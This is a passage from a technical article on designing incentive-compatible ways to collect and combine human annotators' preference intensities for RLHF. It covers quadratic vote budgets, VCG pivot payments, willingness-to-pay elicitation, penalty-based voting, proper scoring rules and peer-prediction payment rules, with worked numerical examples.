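| Design | Gain over coin tosses |
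|---|---|
| Fixed stock of votes, linear cost | 80 |
| One vote per pair | 100 |
| One vote per pair and one bonus vote | 106 |
| Quadratic budget | 112 |
| Best possible, with all intensities known | 115 |

The linear budget does worse than majority voting because each annotator puts all her votes on one pair and has no say on the other three. Casella's design avoids this by letting everyone keep her regular votes. With more pairs, the quadratic budget gets closer to the best possible result.

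### Surveys with credits

Most experiments with quadratic voting have compared it with Likert scales, the survey scales that run from strong opposition to strong support. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 3,200 registered American voters on ten policies. One group used a seven-level Likert scale, another had 100 credits for quadratic voting, and a third group did both.

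In the third group, 13.1% of people chose an end of the Likert scale for at least eight of the ten policies. Only 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight, although they could have cast three on all ten for 90 credits. People who used only quadratic voting took 132 seconds on average and revised 35% of their answers, compared with 102 seconds and 8% for the Likert group. Quarfoot and colleagues take the revisions as a sign of more careful thought, but some people may only have been adjusting their votes to fit the budget.

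Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a policy. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some spent leftover credits on issues they had no opinion about. An annotator who did this would add noise to the prompts she cared least about. The researchers suggest allowing fractional votes or letting people save unused credits.

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) tested whether votes predict what people do. They randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to a Likert scale, a Likert scale with a follow-up question about personal importance, or quadratic voting with 100 credits. Respondents then decided whether, if they won a $100 lottery prize, they would give part of it to a group campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could also write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

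Quadratic votes predicted donations significantly better than Likert answers did. For the later tasks, moving from the bottom to the top of the quadratic scale was associated with a change in behaviour at least twice as large as on the Likert scale. The scales themselves may explain part of this difference, because the highest numbers of votes represent rarer and stronger opinions than "favor a great deal" does. Adding the importance question raised the Likert effect by at most 50%, but in the later tasks the researchers couldn't rule out that this simpler method worked as well as quadratic voting. About 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the other methods.

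*I Can Show What I Really Like (2021)* extended the comparison with Likert scales to a study of how people use technology, and recommended quadratic voting as a promising alternative. In a later experiment, the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) tested the budget and the quadratic cost separately. In its preliminary results, neither a budget with a linear cost nor a quadratic cost without a budget improved significantly on Likert scales. The lab concluded that the budget and the quadratic cost were both necessary.

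None of these surveys decided anything, so respondents had little to gain from answering strategically. The results suggest that a budget can draw more information from people who are trying to answer honestly, but they are not evidence that it resists manipulation.

### Four propositions in California

Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians to vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the 2016 ballot. To give them a small stake, they promised $250 to an organisation supporting each proposition that passed. Participants also divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them. About half then received one bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could vote on all four propositions with a weight of 1, three with 1.2, two with 1.5, or one with 2.

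Participants gave the bonus vote to their highest-rated proposition in 74% of cases. In the quadratic group, 40% of people put their whole budget on one proposition, although only 24% should have done so according to the theory. People with a budget may therefore still overstate how much their first priority matters.

Both methods produced the same four results as majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group's ballots. They measured welfare by the points on the winning side and set coin tosses at 0% and the best possible result at 100%. Averaged over four assumptions about how people vote, the results were:

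| | Bonus-vote group | Quadratic group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| New method | 85% | 98% |
| Samples in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |

The two columns don't give a fair comparison of the methods, because majority voting happened to leave less room for improvement in the quadratic group. The differences in average welfare were also not statistically significant. In simulations using participants' actual ballots, a minority victory sometimes produced lower welfare than majority voting would have. This happened in 28% of the samples with a minority victory under the bonus vote and 36% under quadratic voting.

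### Budgets for annotators

No project published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have given vote budgets to people annotating AI outputs. Some recent projects would need changes before they could use them. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, 599 annotators judged only six samples each. If an annotator was equally likely to feel strongly or weakly about each sample, a quota requiring strong grades on exactly half of them would force her to misreport 16% of her grades on average.

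A more basic problem is that a budget reveals only relative intensity. Someone with intensities of 3 and 4 casts the same votes as someone with intensities of 30 and 40. If a few members of a panel care intensely about every prompt and the rest care about none, a budget gives them all the same influence. Casella and Sanchez point out that quadratic voting is still efficient if people's overall intensities are similar, or if the organiser has decided to count everyone equally. A developer could reasonably decide to count everyone equally, but should recognise that this is a moral choice.

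The problem gets worse when annotators see different prompts. Suppose a medical prompt matters ten times as much to everyone as a greeting, and each annotator has 100 credits for ten prompts:

| Batch | Votes on each medical prompt | Votes on each greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ten greetings | – | 3.2 |
| One medical prompt, nine greetings | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Ten medical prompts | 3.2 | – |

A reward model trained on these votes would give a greeting from the first batch as much weight as a medical prompt from the third. Large random batches would reduce the problem, since everybody would get a similar mix of prompts. A developer could also apply the budget only to prompts that everyone sees. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries first judged prompts the researchers had written and then judged responses to their own prompts.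 A budget would suit the first stage better, if the annotators all saw the same prompts.

Annotators would also need to look through the whole batch before spending their credits, or be able to revise their votes, as Quarfoot's respondents could. An annotator who sees the prompts one at a time has to guess whether more important ones are coming.

### Traded votes and duplicate accounts

Annotators have a reason to cooperate because each extra vote on a prompt costs more than the last. Suppose one annotator cares only about the first prompt and another cares only about the second. Alone, each spends 100 credits to cast 10 votes on her own prompt. If each agrees to cast 7 votes on each prompt, at a cost of 98 credits, the total on each prompt rises to 14. If every vote cost the same, they would gain nothing, because each would have to split her 10 votes into 5 per prompt, and the total on each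 prompt would still be 10.

Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying disadvantage of quadratic voting, with or without a budget. They define a strictly beneficial collusion as one that leaves every option's vote total unchanged, with no member spending more and at least one spending less. The two annotators meet this definition if each casts 5 votes on each prompt, which keeps each prompt's total at 10 and halves what each annotator spends.

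Such a deal is hard to enforce if the votes are secret. Once the second annotator has cast her 7 votes on the first prompt, the first annotator does best by breaking her promise and putting all her credits there too. Colleagues who work for the same vendor and trust each other might keep the deal, but strangers on a crowdsourcing site probably wouldn't.

An annotator with several accounts can get around a quadratic budget without having to trust anyone else. Ten votes on a prompt cost 100 credits from one account, but only 50 when split evenly between two accounts and 10 when split among ten. Duplicate accounts add influence under any voting rule, but here they also let their owner avoid the rising price of extra votes, which was meant to make her choose between prompts. A developer who uses a quadratic budget therefore has to check that each account belongs to a different person.

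## Charging annotators for their influence on the result

A vote budget shows which prompts an annotator cares about most, but not whether she cares more than her colleagues do. To learn this, a developer could charge her money for influence. If the price equals the loss her influence causes everyone else, she has no reason to buy influence that is worth less to her than that loss.

### The pivot payment

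Suppose three annotators compare answers A and B, and each states how many dollars it would be worth to her to have the model give A. A negative number means that she prefers B. Their honest values are +6, −2 and −3, which add up to +1, so A wins. Each annotator then pays the loss that her report imposes on the others:

| Annotator | Her value for A over B | Total of the other two | Winner without her | She pays |
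|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +6 | −5 | B | 5 |
| Second | −2 | +3 | A | 0 |
| Third | −3 | +4 | A | 0 |

Without the first annotator, B would win, which the other two prefer to A by a total of 5. She therefore pays 5 for a result worth 6 to her. The other two pay nothing because A would still win if either of them were absent.

If the third annotator reports −5 instead of −3, the total falls to −1 and B wins. Her colleagues lose 4 in total, so she pays a charge of 4 for a change that is worth 3 to her.

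To see why honesty is always best, let $v$ be an annotator's true value for A over B and $T$ the total of her colleagues' reports. If $T$ is negative, she can have B for free or A for a payment of $-T$. If $T$ is positive, she can have A for free or B for a payment of $T$. Her report affects whether she pays, but not how much. In both cases, A leaves her better off than B by $v + T$. The developer picks A exactly when her report plus $T$ is positive, so reporting $v$ always gets her the better option.

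The rule is therefore strategyproof, and it also works with three or more answers. If $b_j(x)$ is annotator $j$'s reported value for answer $x$, and $x^*$ is the answer with the highest total, annotator $i$ pays

$$c_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x^*).$$

Economists call this way of charging annotators the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because the theorem allows people to have any preferences over the possible results, whereas here a result includes a payment, and everyone prefers to pay less.

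Sometimes nobody has to pay. On the earlier panel with three mild supporters of A and two strong supporters of B, B wins by 8 to 3. B would still win by 4 to 3 if either of its supporters were absent, so neither owes anything.

### Groups that share a model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, extended the pivot payment to groups that share one model, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The developer then trains the policy $\theta$ that maximises

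$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta),$$

where $w_i$ is the size of group $i$, $v_i(\theta)$ is the average reward that its reward model gives the policy's answers, and $D(\theta)$ is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rewards can't be negative, and every group has to use the same scale, for example one with a maximum of 1.

Without charges, a group rarely does best by reporting honestly. If it likes some answers more than others but gives every answer a reward above 0, it can always gain by reporting a lower reward for the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report. Sun and colleagues show that if its lowest reward is already 0, some other lie will usually help.

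They therefore charge each group

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\theta^*).$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the developer's objective without group $i$'s own term, $\theta^*$ is the policy trained on all the reports, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the policy the developer would train without group $i$. Because $W_{-i}$ includes the penalty $D$, the group is also charged for its effect on $D$, as if the original model were another participant.

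Suppose two groups have one member each and the model can give only two answers, which it originally gives equally often. The first group values the answers at 1 and 0.5, and the second values them at 0 and 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The table shows what happens if the first group falsely reports that it values the second answer at 0.

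| | First group is honest | First group exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first answer | 38% | 50% |
| Value to the first group | 0.689 | 0.750 |
| Charge | 0.028 | 0.120 |
| Value minus charge | 0.661 | 0.630 |

Sun and colleagues prove that honesty about both the reward model and the group's size is always a best reply, and that charges are never negative and never exceed what the policy is worth to an honest group. For common penalties such as this one, any other charges that make honesty a best reply differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A developer can therefore add a fixed fee or discount, but can't make influence cheaper without giving groups a reason to lie.

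The guarantee weakens only gradually if the developer's measurements are imprecise. If the rewards the developer uses are always within ε of the reported ones, a group can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its reward model. But the method needs an objective that is a sum over groups, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which focuses on the worst-off group.

The researchers tested the charges with Llama-2 7B, an older open model. In one task, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and another wanted funny ones; in a second, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. The researchers chose each policy from a fixed set of blends of two trained models instead of training a new one for every set of reports. A group could get a policy it preferred by overstating its size or by marking down what the other group liked, but the charge always outweighed the benefit. The test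 adds little to the proof because it covered only these two kinds of lie and involved no people.

Computing the charges exactly takes an extra training run for each group. This may be practical for five hospitals, but not for the more than 6,400 annotators of the Nvidia dataset. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can stop each extra run early, which keeps honesty a best reply but may leave him owing money to some groups. Or he can use versions of the model saved during the main run, which requires no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty.

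The proof also assumes that a unit of reward is worth a unit of money to every member. If the first group in the example valued each unit of reward at ten units of money, exaggerating would bring it a benefit worth 0.61 and raise its charge by 0.09.

### Charging for a shift in the average

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, designed a similar charge for individual annotators. Each annotator gives the answers probabilities that sum to 1, according to how much she likes them, and the developer combines the annotators' probabilities into a single distribution.

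Under some rules for combining opinions, one annotator can easily control the result. Suppose the developer takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. One annotator believes the probabilities of two answers are 0.6 and 0.4, while everyone else reports 0.2 and 0.8. If she reports honestly, the combined opinion is 1/3 and 2/3. If she instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the combined opinion matches her own, 0.6 and 0.4, however many colleagues she has.

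Park and colleagues choose the combined opinion that minimises the total distance from all the annotators' reports. Each annotator pays the amount by which her report increases the other annotators' total distance from the result. Park and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then a best reply whatever the others report, provided that each annotator wants the result to be close to her own opinion.

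The same formula can charge annotators for steering an average grade. If distance means the squared difference between two grades, the combined grade is the mean. An annotator on a panel of $n$ who gives a grade $g$, when her colleagues average $m$, pays

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,(g-m)^2.$$

The charge rises with the square of how far she moves the mean, much like the price of votes under a quadratic budget. On the earlier panel of five, an annotator thought an answer deserved an 8 and her colleagues averaged 6. Without a charge, her best grade was 10. With one, it is 8:

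| Her grade | Panel average | Her loss from the result | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Park and colleagues' experiments were about learning different people's preferences and combining several rewards, and did not test the charge.

Sun and colleagues cite related work on truthful payments in auctions where advertisers compete to influence a model's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues later used no payments and accepted approximate honesty.

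### Asking what a better answer is worth

A pivot payment depends on what an annotator's colleagues report, but a random price can take their place. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described a way to find out how much one person would pay for something. Applied to a better answer, it has three steps:

1. The annotator states the most she would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one.
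2. The organiser draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than her stated amount, she gets the better answer and pays the price drawn. Otherwise, she gets the worse answer and pays nothing.

Suppose the better answer is worth $3 to the annotator and every price between $0 and $10 is equally likely. If she says $5, her lie matters only when the price falls between $3 and $5, which happens a fifth of the time. She then pays $4 on average for something worth $3, so the lie costs her 20 cents on average over all prices. If she says $1, she loses the same amount by missing purchases priced between $1 and $3. In general, misstating her value by $e$ dollars costs her $e^2/20$ dollars on average.

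Small lies therefore cost the annotator very little, and they become profitable if the developer also trains a reward model on the stated amounts. If each extra dollar she states is worth 5 cents to her in influence over the model, her best strategy is to overstate her value by 50 cents.

Whitfill and Slocum measured willingness to pay by asking annotators to state the most they would happily spend to get the better response, but did not charge them. They acknowledge that real payments would be ideal, but say that experiments usually find no major difference between hypothetical and real amounts. This is weak reassurance when annotators could gain influence by naming a larger sum.

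The proof that rankings alone can't always identify a developer's favourite model uses two models, each better on one of two prompts. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their rankings would be identical, so an algorithm that uses only rankings has to pick the same model for both, and one developer doesn't get their favourite.

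The CardinalPrefs dataset contains more than 25,000 judgements by five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had done similar work. They earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with each other. They reported anecdotally that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. In a small separate test, they agreed about 67% of the time. Each training item has only one annotator's amount, so no other annotator's figure would offset an exaggeration. Some amounts aren't in money, because annotators sometimes rated an improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

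Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the stated amounts and another only on which answer won. On new items, the first model's mean squared error in predicting the stated amounts was 55.92% lower than the second's. The amounts therefore contain a consistent signal that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't recover from rankings, although the first model was bound to have some advantage because the second was trained without them.

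Another experiment is more informative because it checked the results against a separate judgement, in which annotators compared two whole models that differed on only three prompts, as well as the individual answers. Training on amounts favoured a model the annotator liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on rankings. A full chatbot trained on CardinalPrefs won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, compared with 3.8% for a chatbot trained on rankings. None of these results shows how annotators would behave if they wanted to steer the model.

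### Penalties instead of money

A developer who can't charge money for influence could require something else in return, for example that annotators wait or do a tedious task. Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, asked when such penalties are worthwhile. Someone else receives the money from a fine, but nobody benefits from the time an annotator wastes, so the penalties have to improve the decision by enough to outweigh that loss.

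In his model, people choose between two options, and a person's intensity is the largest penalty she would accept to get the option she prefers. Let $F(x)$ be the share of people with an intensity below $x$, and $f(x)$ the density at $x$. If people dislike the penalty equally, the answer depends on

$$H(x) = \frac{1-F(x)}{f(x)}.$$

$H(x)$ is the net benefit of giving people with intensity $x$ a better chance of winning, after subtracting the penalties needed to make everyone report honestly. If $H$ falls as intensity rises, the penalties needed to identify strong preferences outweigh the benefit, and a simple majority vote without penalties is best. If $H$ rises, the best rule gives each person a weight of $H(x)$ and picks the option with the larger total weight.

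When intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier comparison of vote budgets, $H(x) = 1-x$, so majority voting is best. Penalties are worthwhile when many people are nearly indifferent and a few care a great deal. For example, if intensities follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 1/2, half of all annotators have an intensity below about a quarter of the average, while 4% have more than five times the average. The weights are then proportional to the square root of intensity.

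Among the three annotators from the first example, B's supporters have a total weight of $\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}$, or 3.15, and A's supporter has 2.45, so B wins although A is worth more in total. Each winner's penalty is the lowest intensity she could have reported without changing the result, which is about 0.5 for the second annotator and 1.1 for the third. The table shows the value of the result to the winning side, minus all penalties, for this panel and for one where the first annotator's value is 30 instead of 6.

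| Rule | First annotator at +6 | First annotator at +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 | 5 |
| Pivot payment as a wasted penalty | 1 | 25 |
| Kwiek's rule | 3.4 | 20.1 |

Kwiek's rule has the highest average of the three over all the panels this distribution produces, though it isn't the best on either panel.

A simpler option is to impose the same cost on everyone who votes, so that only people who care enough take part. Kwiek calculated the results for a committee of seven in which this cost kept out everyone whose intensity was below 0.3 times the average. Voting with this cost did better than free majority voting when intensities varied enough, though not as well as his best rule.

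Penalties work best if the people who care most about the result mind the penalty least, because they can then show how much they care while losing little. Waiting would be a poor penalty for annotators with an hourly wage, since the developer would be paying them to wait. The developer could instead require a written reason for every "much better". Annotators on a fixed fee per item would spend the extra time unpaid, and the developer would get something useful from it. In Kwiek's model, penalties are easier to justify if part of what the penalized person loses benefits someone else.

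### Wealth and refunds

A charge of $5 matters less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. If the first annotator is rich, her +6 may reflect a weaker preference than the third annotator's −3. With two answers, each annotator still does best by stating the most she would pay, but the totals measure wealth as well as strength of preference. Dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum suggest, removes differences in wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. When an annotator grades many prompts, charges on some may also leave her less able to pay for others.

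If a developer returned the money to the panel to make the charges fairer, annotators would again have a reason to exaggerate. In the first example, returning the first annotator's $5 in equal shares would give each person $1.67. If the third annotator then reported −3.9 instead of −3, A would still win, but the first annotator would pay $5.90 and each share would rise to $1.97.

Kwiek notes that the money annotators pay could go to someone with no stake in the result. The developer could keep it, but would then earn more by showing annotators pairs they disagreed on.

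The economists Kenneth Arrow, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described a budget-balanced alternative in 1979. Each annotator pays her colleagues the average loss that her report would cause them, instead of the actual loss. She can't increase what she receives from them by lying, because it doesn't depend on her own report. But this method is only incentive compatible, not strategyproof, and the developer has to know how likely each preference is.

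### Collusion

Pivot payments do not protect against annotators who lie together. If the second and third annotators each report −7, B wins by 14 to 6. Removing just one of them would still leave B ahead by 7 to 6, so neither is pivotal and both get the result they want without paying.

Such a deal may be easier to keep than vote trading under a quadratic budget, where each side gains by breaking its promise. Once the second annotator has reported −7, the third gets B without paying whether she reports −7 or −3, so she gains nothing by breaking her promise. The deal still requires some trust, because if the third reports −3, the second has to pay 3 for a result worth 2 to her.

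An annotator with two accounts doesn't need to trust anyone. The third annotator could report −7 from each account, and neither account would have to pay. Capping the grades doesn't solve the problem either. On the panel with three mild supporters of A, A wins by 12 to 8 if all three report the maximum of 4. Removing any one of them would leave an 8 to 8 tie, so none of the three has to pay.

### Annotators who expect to be paid

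Most annotators grade answers to earn money, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF projects do not charge annotators. They suggest that a government could tax annotators or a large AI company could use negative payments.

Honesty remains a best reply when the developer deducts the charges from a fee, because the fee doesn't depend on what anyone reports. If the developer pays each of the three annotators $10 before charges, the first takes home $5 and the others $10.

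The greater difficulty is that charges lead an annotator to report what the result is worth to her. Someone hired to compare two pieces of medical advice, A and B, may see that A is much better for patients, yet be unwilling to pay anything to have the model give it. Her honest report of what A is worth to her is then 0, which she can give without reading either answer. If she reports her professional opinion, she risks a charge and gains nothing. Under Park and colleagues' rule, she would do best to report the average grade she expects from the other annotators, since only a grade equal to their average carries no charge.

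Charges therefore suit people who will use the model or live with its effects better than hired graders. Sun and colleagues have in mind hospitals and company departments, which belong to the first group and would share the cost of training anyway.

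## Paying annotators for accurate grades

A hired grader who will never use the model still wants to be paid, so a developer can make her pay depend on the accuracy of her grades. He then needs something to compare the grades with. If they report her belief about a fact, he can sometimes use the fact itself, but if they report her taste, he has only the other annotators' grades.

### Why squared errors reward honesty

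Suppose an annotator thinks an answer is correct with probability $p$ and reports $r$. The developer later checks the answer and sets $x$ to 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. He then pays her a bonus of

$$b\,[1-(x-r)^2].$$

The squared error $(x-r)^2$ is the quadratic score, or Brier score. The annotator expects $x$ to be 1 with probability $p$, so her expected bonus is

$$b\,[1-p(1-r)^2-(1-p)r^2] = b\,[1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2].$$

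Her report affects only the last term, $(r-p)^2$, which is zero if she reports her true belief and positive otherwise, so the quadratic score is a proper scoring rule. The table shows her expected payment from a $1 bonus when she is 70% sure, both under this rule and if the developer deducts the distance between her report and the outcome instead of its square.

| Her report | Expected bonus, squared error | Expected bonus, plain distance |
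|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 0.7 | $0.79 | $0.58 |
| 0.9 | $0.75 | $0.66 |
| 1.0 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

With the plain distance, her expected bonus is linear in $r$, so she does best to report an end of the scale, as she would on a large panel that adds up points. With the squared error, she does best to report the available level closest to her belief, even if the scale has only five levels, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

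The bonus also gives her a reason to read the answer. Suppose she initially thinks the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that reading it would leave her 90% sure one way or the other. Without reading, she reports 0.5 and expects 75 cents. If she reads first, she expects 91 cents, so reading raises her expected bonus by 16 cents.

One of the many other proper scoring rules is the logarithmic rule, which pays an annotator according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. With three or more possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper rule whose score doesn't depend on how she divided the remaining probability, as Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) note in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*. But an annotator who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity.

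### Paying with influence over later rounds

Hao and Duan use influence instead of money as the reward. In their traffic example, a navigation app takes a weighted average of drivers' estimates of the probability that a road is congested. Once road sensors show who was right, the app adjusts each driver's weight for the next round. Each driver wants the largest total weight over all rounds.

A scoring rule that seems sensible can easily reward misreporting. Suppose the app gives a driver a weight of 1 if her report was within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it was further away but within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who believes there is a 60% chance of congestion and reports 0.6 gets 0.5 if the road is congested and 0 if it is clear, for an average of 0.3. If she reports 0.8 instead, she gets 1 whenever the road is congested, for an average of 0.6. Even a report of 0.5, which gives the app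 no information, would get her a weight of 0.5 in either case, more than the average for her honest report.

Hedge, a standard rule in machine learning, multiplies a worker's weight by $e^{-\eta(x-r)^2}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how quickly weights change. Hao and Duan prove that this isn't safe either, although it is built on the quadratic score. With a learning rate of 1, a worker who is 80% sure does best to report about 0.90. Their own rule uses a straight line instead of an exponential curve, and multiplies the weight by

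$$1-\alpha(x-r)^2,$$

taking the average squared error if a round has several questions. The next table compares the two rules for this worker, with $\eta$ and $\alpha$ both set to 1.

| Rule and report | Weight kept if she is right | Weight kept if she is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.8 | 96.1% | 52.7% | 87.4% |
| Exponential, 0.9 | 99.0% | 44.5% | 88.1% |
| Linear, 0.8 | 96.0% | 36.0% | 84.0% |
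| Linear, 0.9 | 99.0% | 19.0% | 83.0% |

The exponential rule penalises large errors too little, so an annotator can raise her expected weight by reporting more confidence than she has. Under the linear rule, her expected weight is a constant minus a multiple of her expected quadratic score, so she maximises it by reporting honestly. Any weight she loses now also lowers her weight in every later round, so she can't gain by lying early and being honest later.

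At realistic settings, the flaw in the exponential rule is small. For five workers and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets the learning rate at about 0.053. At that rate, a worker who is 80% sure in a round with a single question would do best to report about 80.5%. The linear rule's guarantee also has a gap. It covers a worker's own weight, but her influence depends on her share of the total weight, which also changes with her colleagues' weights.

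Hao and Duan measure the platform's performance by its regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the most accurate single worker. With $N$ workers and $T$ rounds, the linear rule keeps regret below

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}},$$

so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. It does so slowly. With five workers, the bound is about 0.12 per round after 500 rounds, which would take almost ten years if rounds were weekly, as the paper suggests they might be. After 20 rounds it is 0.60, which is no help, since a platform that always predicted 0.5 would have a squared error of only 0.25.

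In simulations, the rule did better than these bounds. One of five simulated workers always came within 0.1 of the truth, another was off by about half the scale, and three leaned towards the wrong answer. After 500 rounds, the accurate worker had more than 90% of the total weight. In a version where the platform could ask only one worker per round, that worker had nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. This was an easy test, because none of the other workers did better than chance.

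Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether a radio channel was busy or idle. Over 20 rounds, their rule had the highest win rate, and the median came second. The win rate is the share of test questions that the trained model got right and the original model got wrong, so it doesn't count questions on which training made the model worse. Hao and Duan attribute the poor results of Hedge to false reports. But if the learning rate was low, the best lie was small, and the simulated workers may have lied more than was in their interest. The beliefs came from radio measurements, not from people, so the experiment couldn't test how people respond to such a rule.

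All weights start at 1 and can only fall, so an inaccurate worker would gain by opening a new account unless the platform gave newcomers a low weight. But a low starting weight also holds back accurate newcomers. Hao and Duan give an upper limit on how long a more accurate newcomer needs to overtake an established worker. For a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established worker's weight and has an average squared error 0.1 lower, the limit is about 430 rounds at a learning rate of 0.053.

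These payments depend on a later check of the annotators' answers. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack anything like the road sensors. A developer could have experts check some answers, and the experts needn't be perfect. If they are wrong 5% of the time, an annotator who is 90% sure of an answer does best to report 86%, her estimate of the chance that the experts will agree with it. Hao and Duan show that, in general, her best report differs from her belief by no more than the checker's error rate.

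### Scoring annotators against each other

Without any such check, a developer might reward agreement. A common statistical method estimates the true answers and each worker's reliability, using each to estimate the other. Hao and Duan show that workers learn to follow the majority under this method. Suppose the platform starts by assuming that each of five workers is right 80% of the time, and four of them say a road is congested. The method gives the fifth worker a 99.9% chance of being right if she agrees and a 1.5% chance if she disagrees, even if she is the only one who looked at the road.

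Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare annotators' reports more carefully. Suppose 80% of answers are sound and 20% are poor. Each annotator, judging independently, finds a flaw in 10% of the sound answers and 60% of the poor ones, so she finds a flaw in 20% of answers overall. A colleague has a 40% chance of finding a flaw in an answer if she found one there, and a 15% chance if she didn't.

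Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) describe three rules of this kind in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*:

- **Output agreement** pays 1 point if her report matches a colleague's.
- **Peer truth serum** pays more for matching on a rare report. The payment is 1 divided by how common the report usually is, so here a match on "flawed" pays 5 and a match on "fine" pays 1.25.
- **Correlated agreement** pays 1 point if she matches her colleague on the same answer, but takes 1 point away if her report also matches what he said about a different answer.

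The table shows her expected score if her colleague is honest, and each annotator's average score if the whole panel behaves the same way.

| | Output agreement | Peer truth serum | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw, reports "flawed" | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Finds a flaw, reports "fine" | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Finds no flaw, reports "fine" | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.05 |
| Finds no flaw, reports "flawed" | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
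| Everyone is honest | 0.76 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| Everyone always reports "fine" | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Everyone always reports "flawed" | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

Output agreement fails because an annotator who has found a flaw still expects most colleagues to have missed it, which gives her a reason not to report it. Peer truth serum corrects this by paying her more for a match on the rarer report. Honest reporting then requires only that a colleague be more likely to report a flaw when she has found one than when she hasn't.

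Honesty is then an equilibrium, but so is reporting "flawed" every time without reading anything, which pays four times as much. If the developer instead calculated each report's frequency from the panel's own reports, each member of a unanimous panel would earn only 1 point, less than on an honest panel. Correlated agreement removes the reward for unanimity, because annotators who always give the same report match as often across different answers as they do on the same answer.

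Subtracting the match rate on different answers doesn't remove the reward for a shared shortcut. Suppose 80% of answers are long, and the whole panel reports "fine" for long answers and "flawed" for short ones. Their reports would always match on the same answer and would match 68% of the time on different answers, so each annotator would earn 0.32 on average, four times what honest reading earns. Annotators could do this without conspiring, just by noticing that length predicts their colleagues' reports.

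Zhang and colleagues address another weakness, which is that the usual proofs cover only the average score. Many employers pay a bonus to workers who score above some threshold. If the developer used peer truth serum on one answer and paid a bonus only for the top score of 5, an annotator who always reported "flawed" would earn the bonus 20% of the time, compared with 8% for an honest annotator, even though honesty would give a higher average score. They therefore ask for a stronger property: for every threshold, honesty should give an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones.

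A developer can get this property by turning each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, but the extra luck makes it harder to tell careful annotators from careless ones. He can reduce the luck by splitting the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results. Zhang and colleagues also propose enforced agreement, in which the developer fixes in advance how many times each of two reports will count. If he allows 50 of each and an annotator reports "fine" on 80 answers out of 100, he changes 30 of these at random to "flawed" before comparing her reports with a colleague's. She then gains nothing by overusing the common report, much as quotas stop an annotator from calling every preference strong. With three or more possible reports, however, enforced agreement guarantees only that honesty gives the best average score, so it suits binary labels better than graded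 scales.

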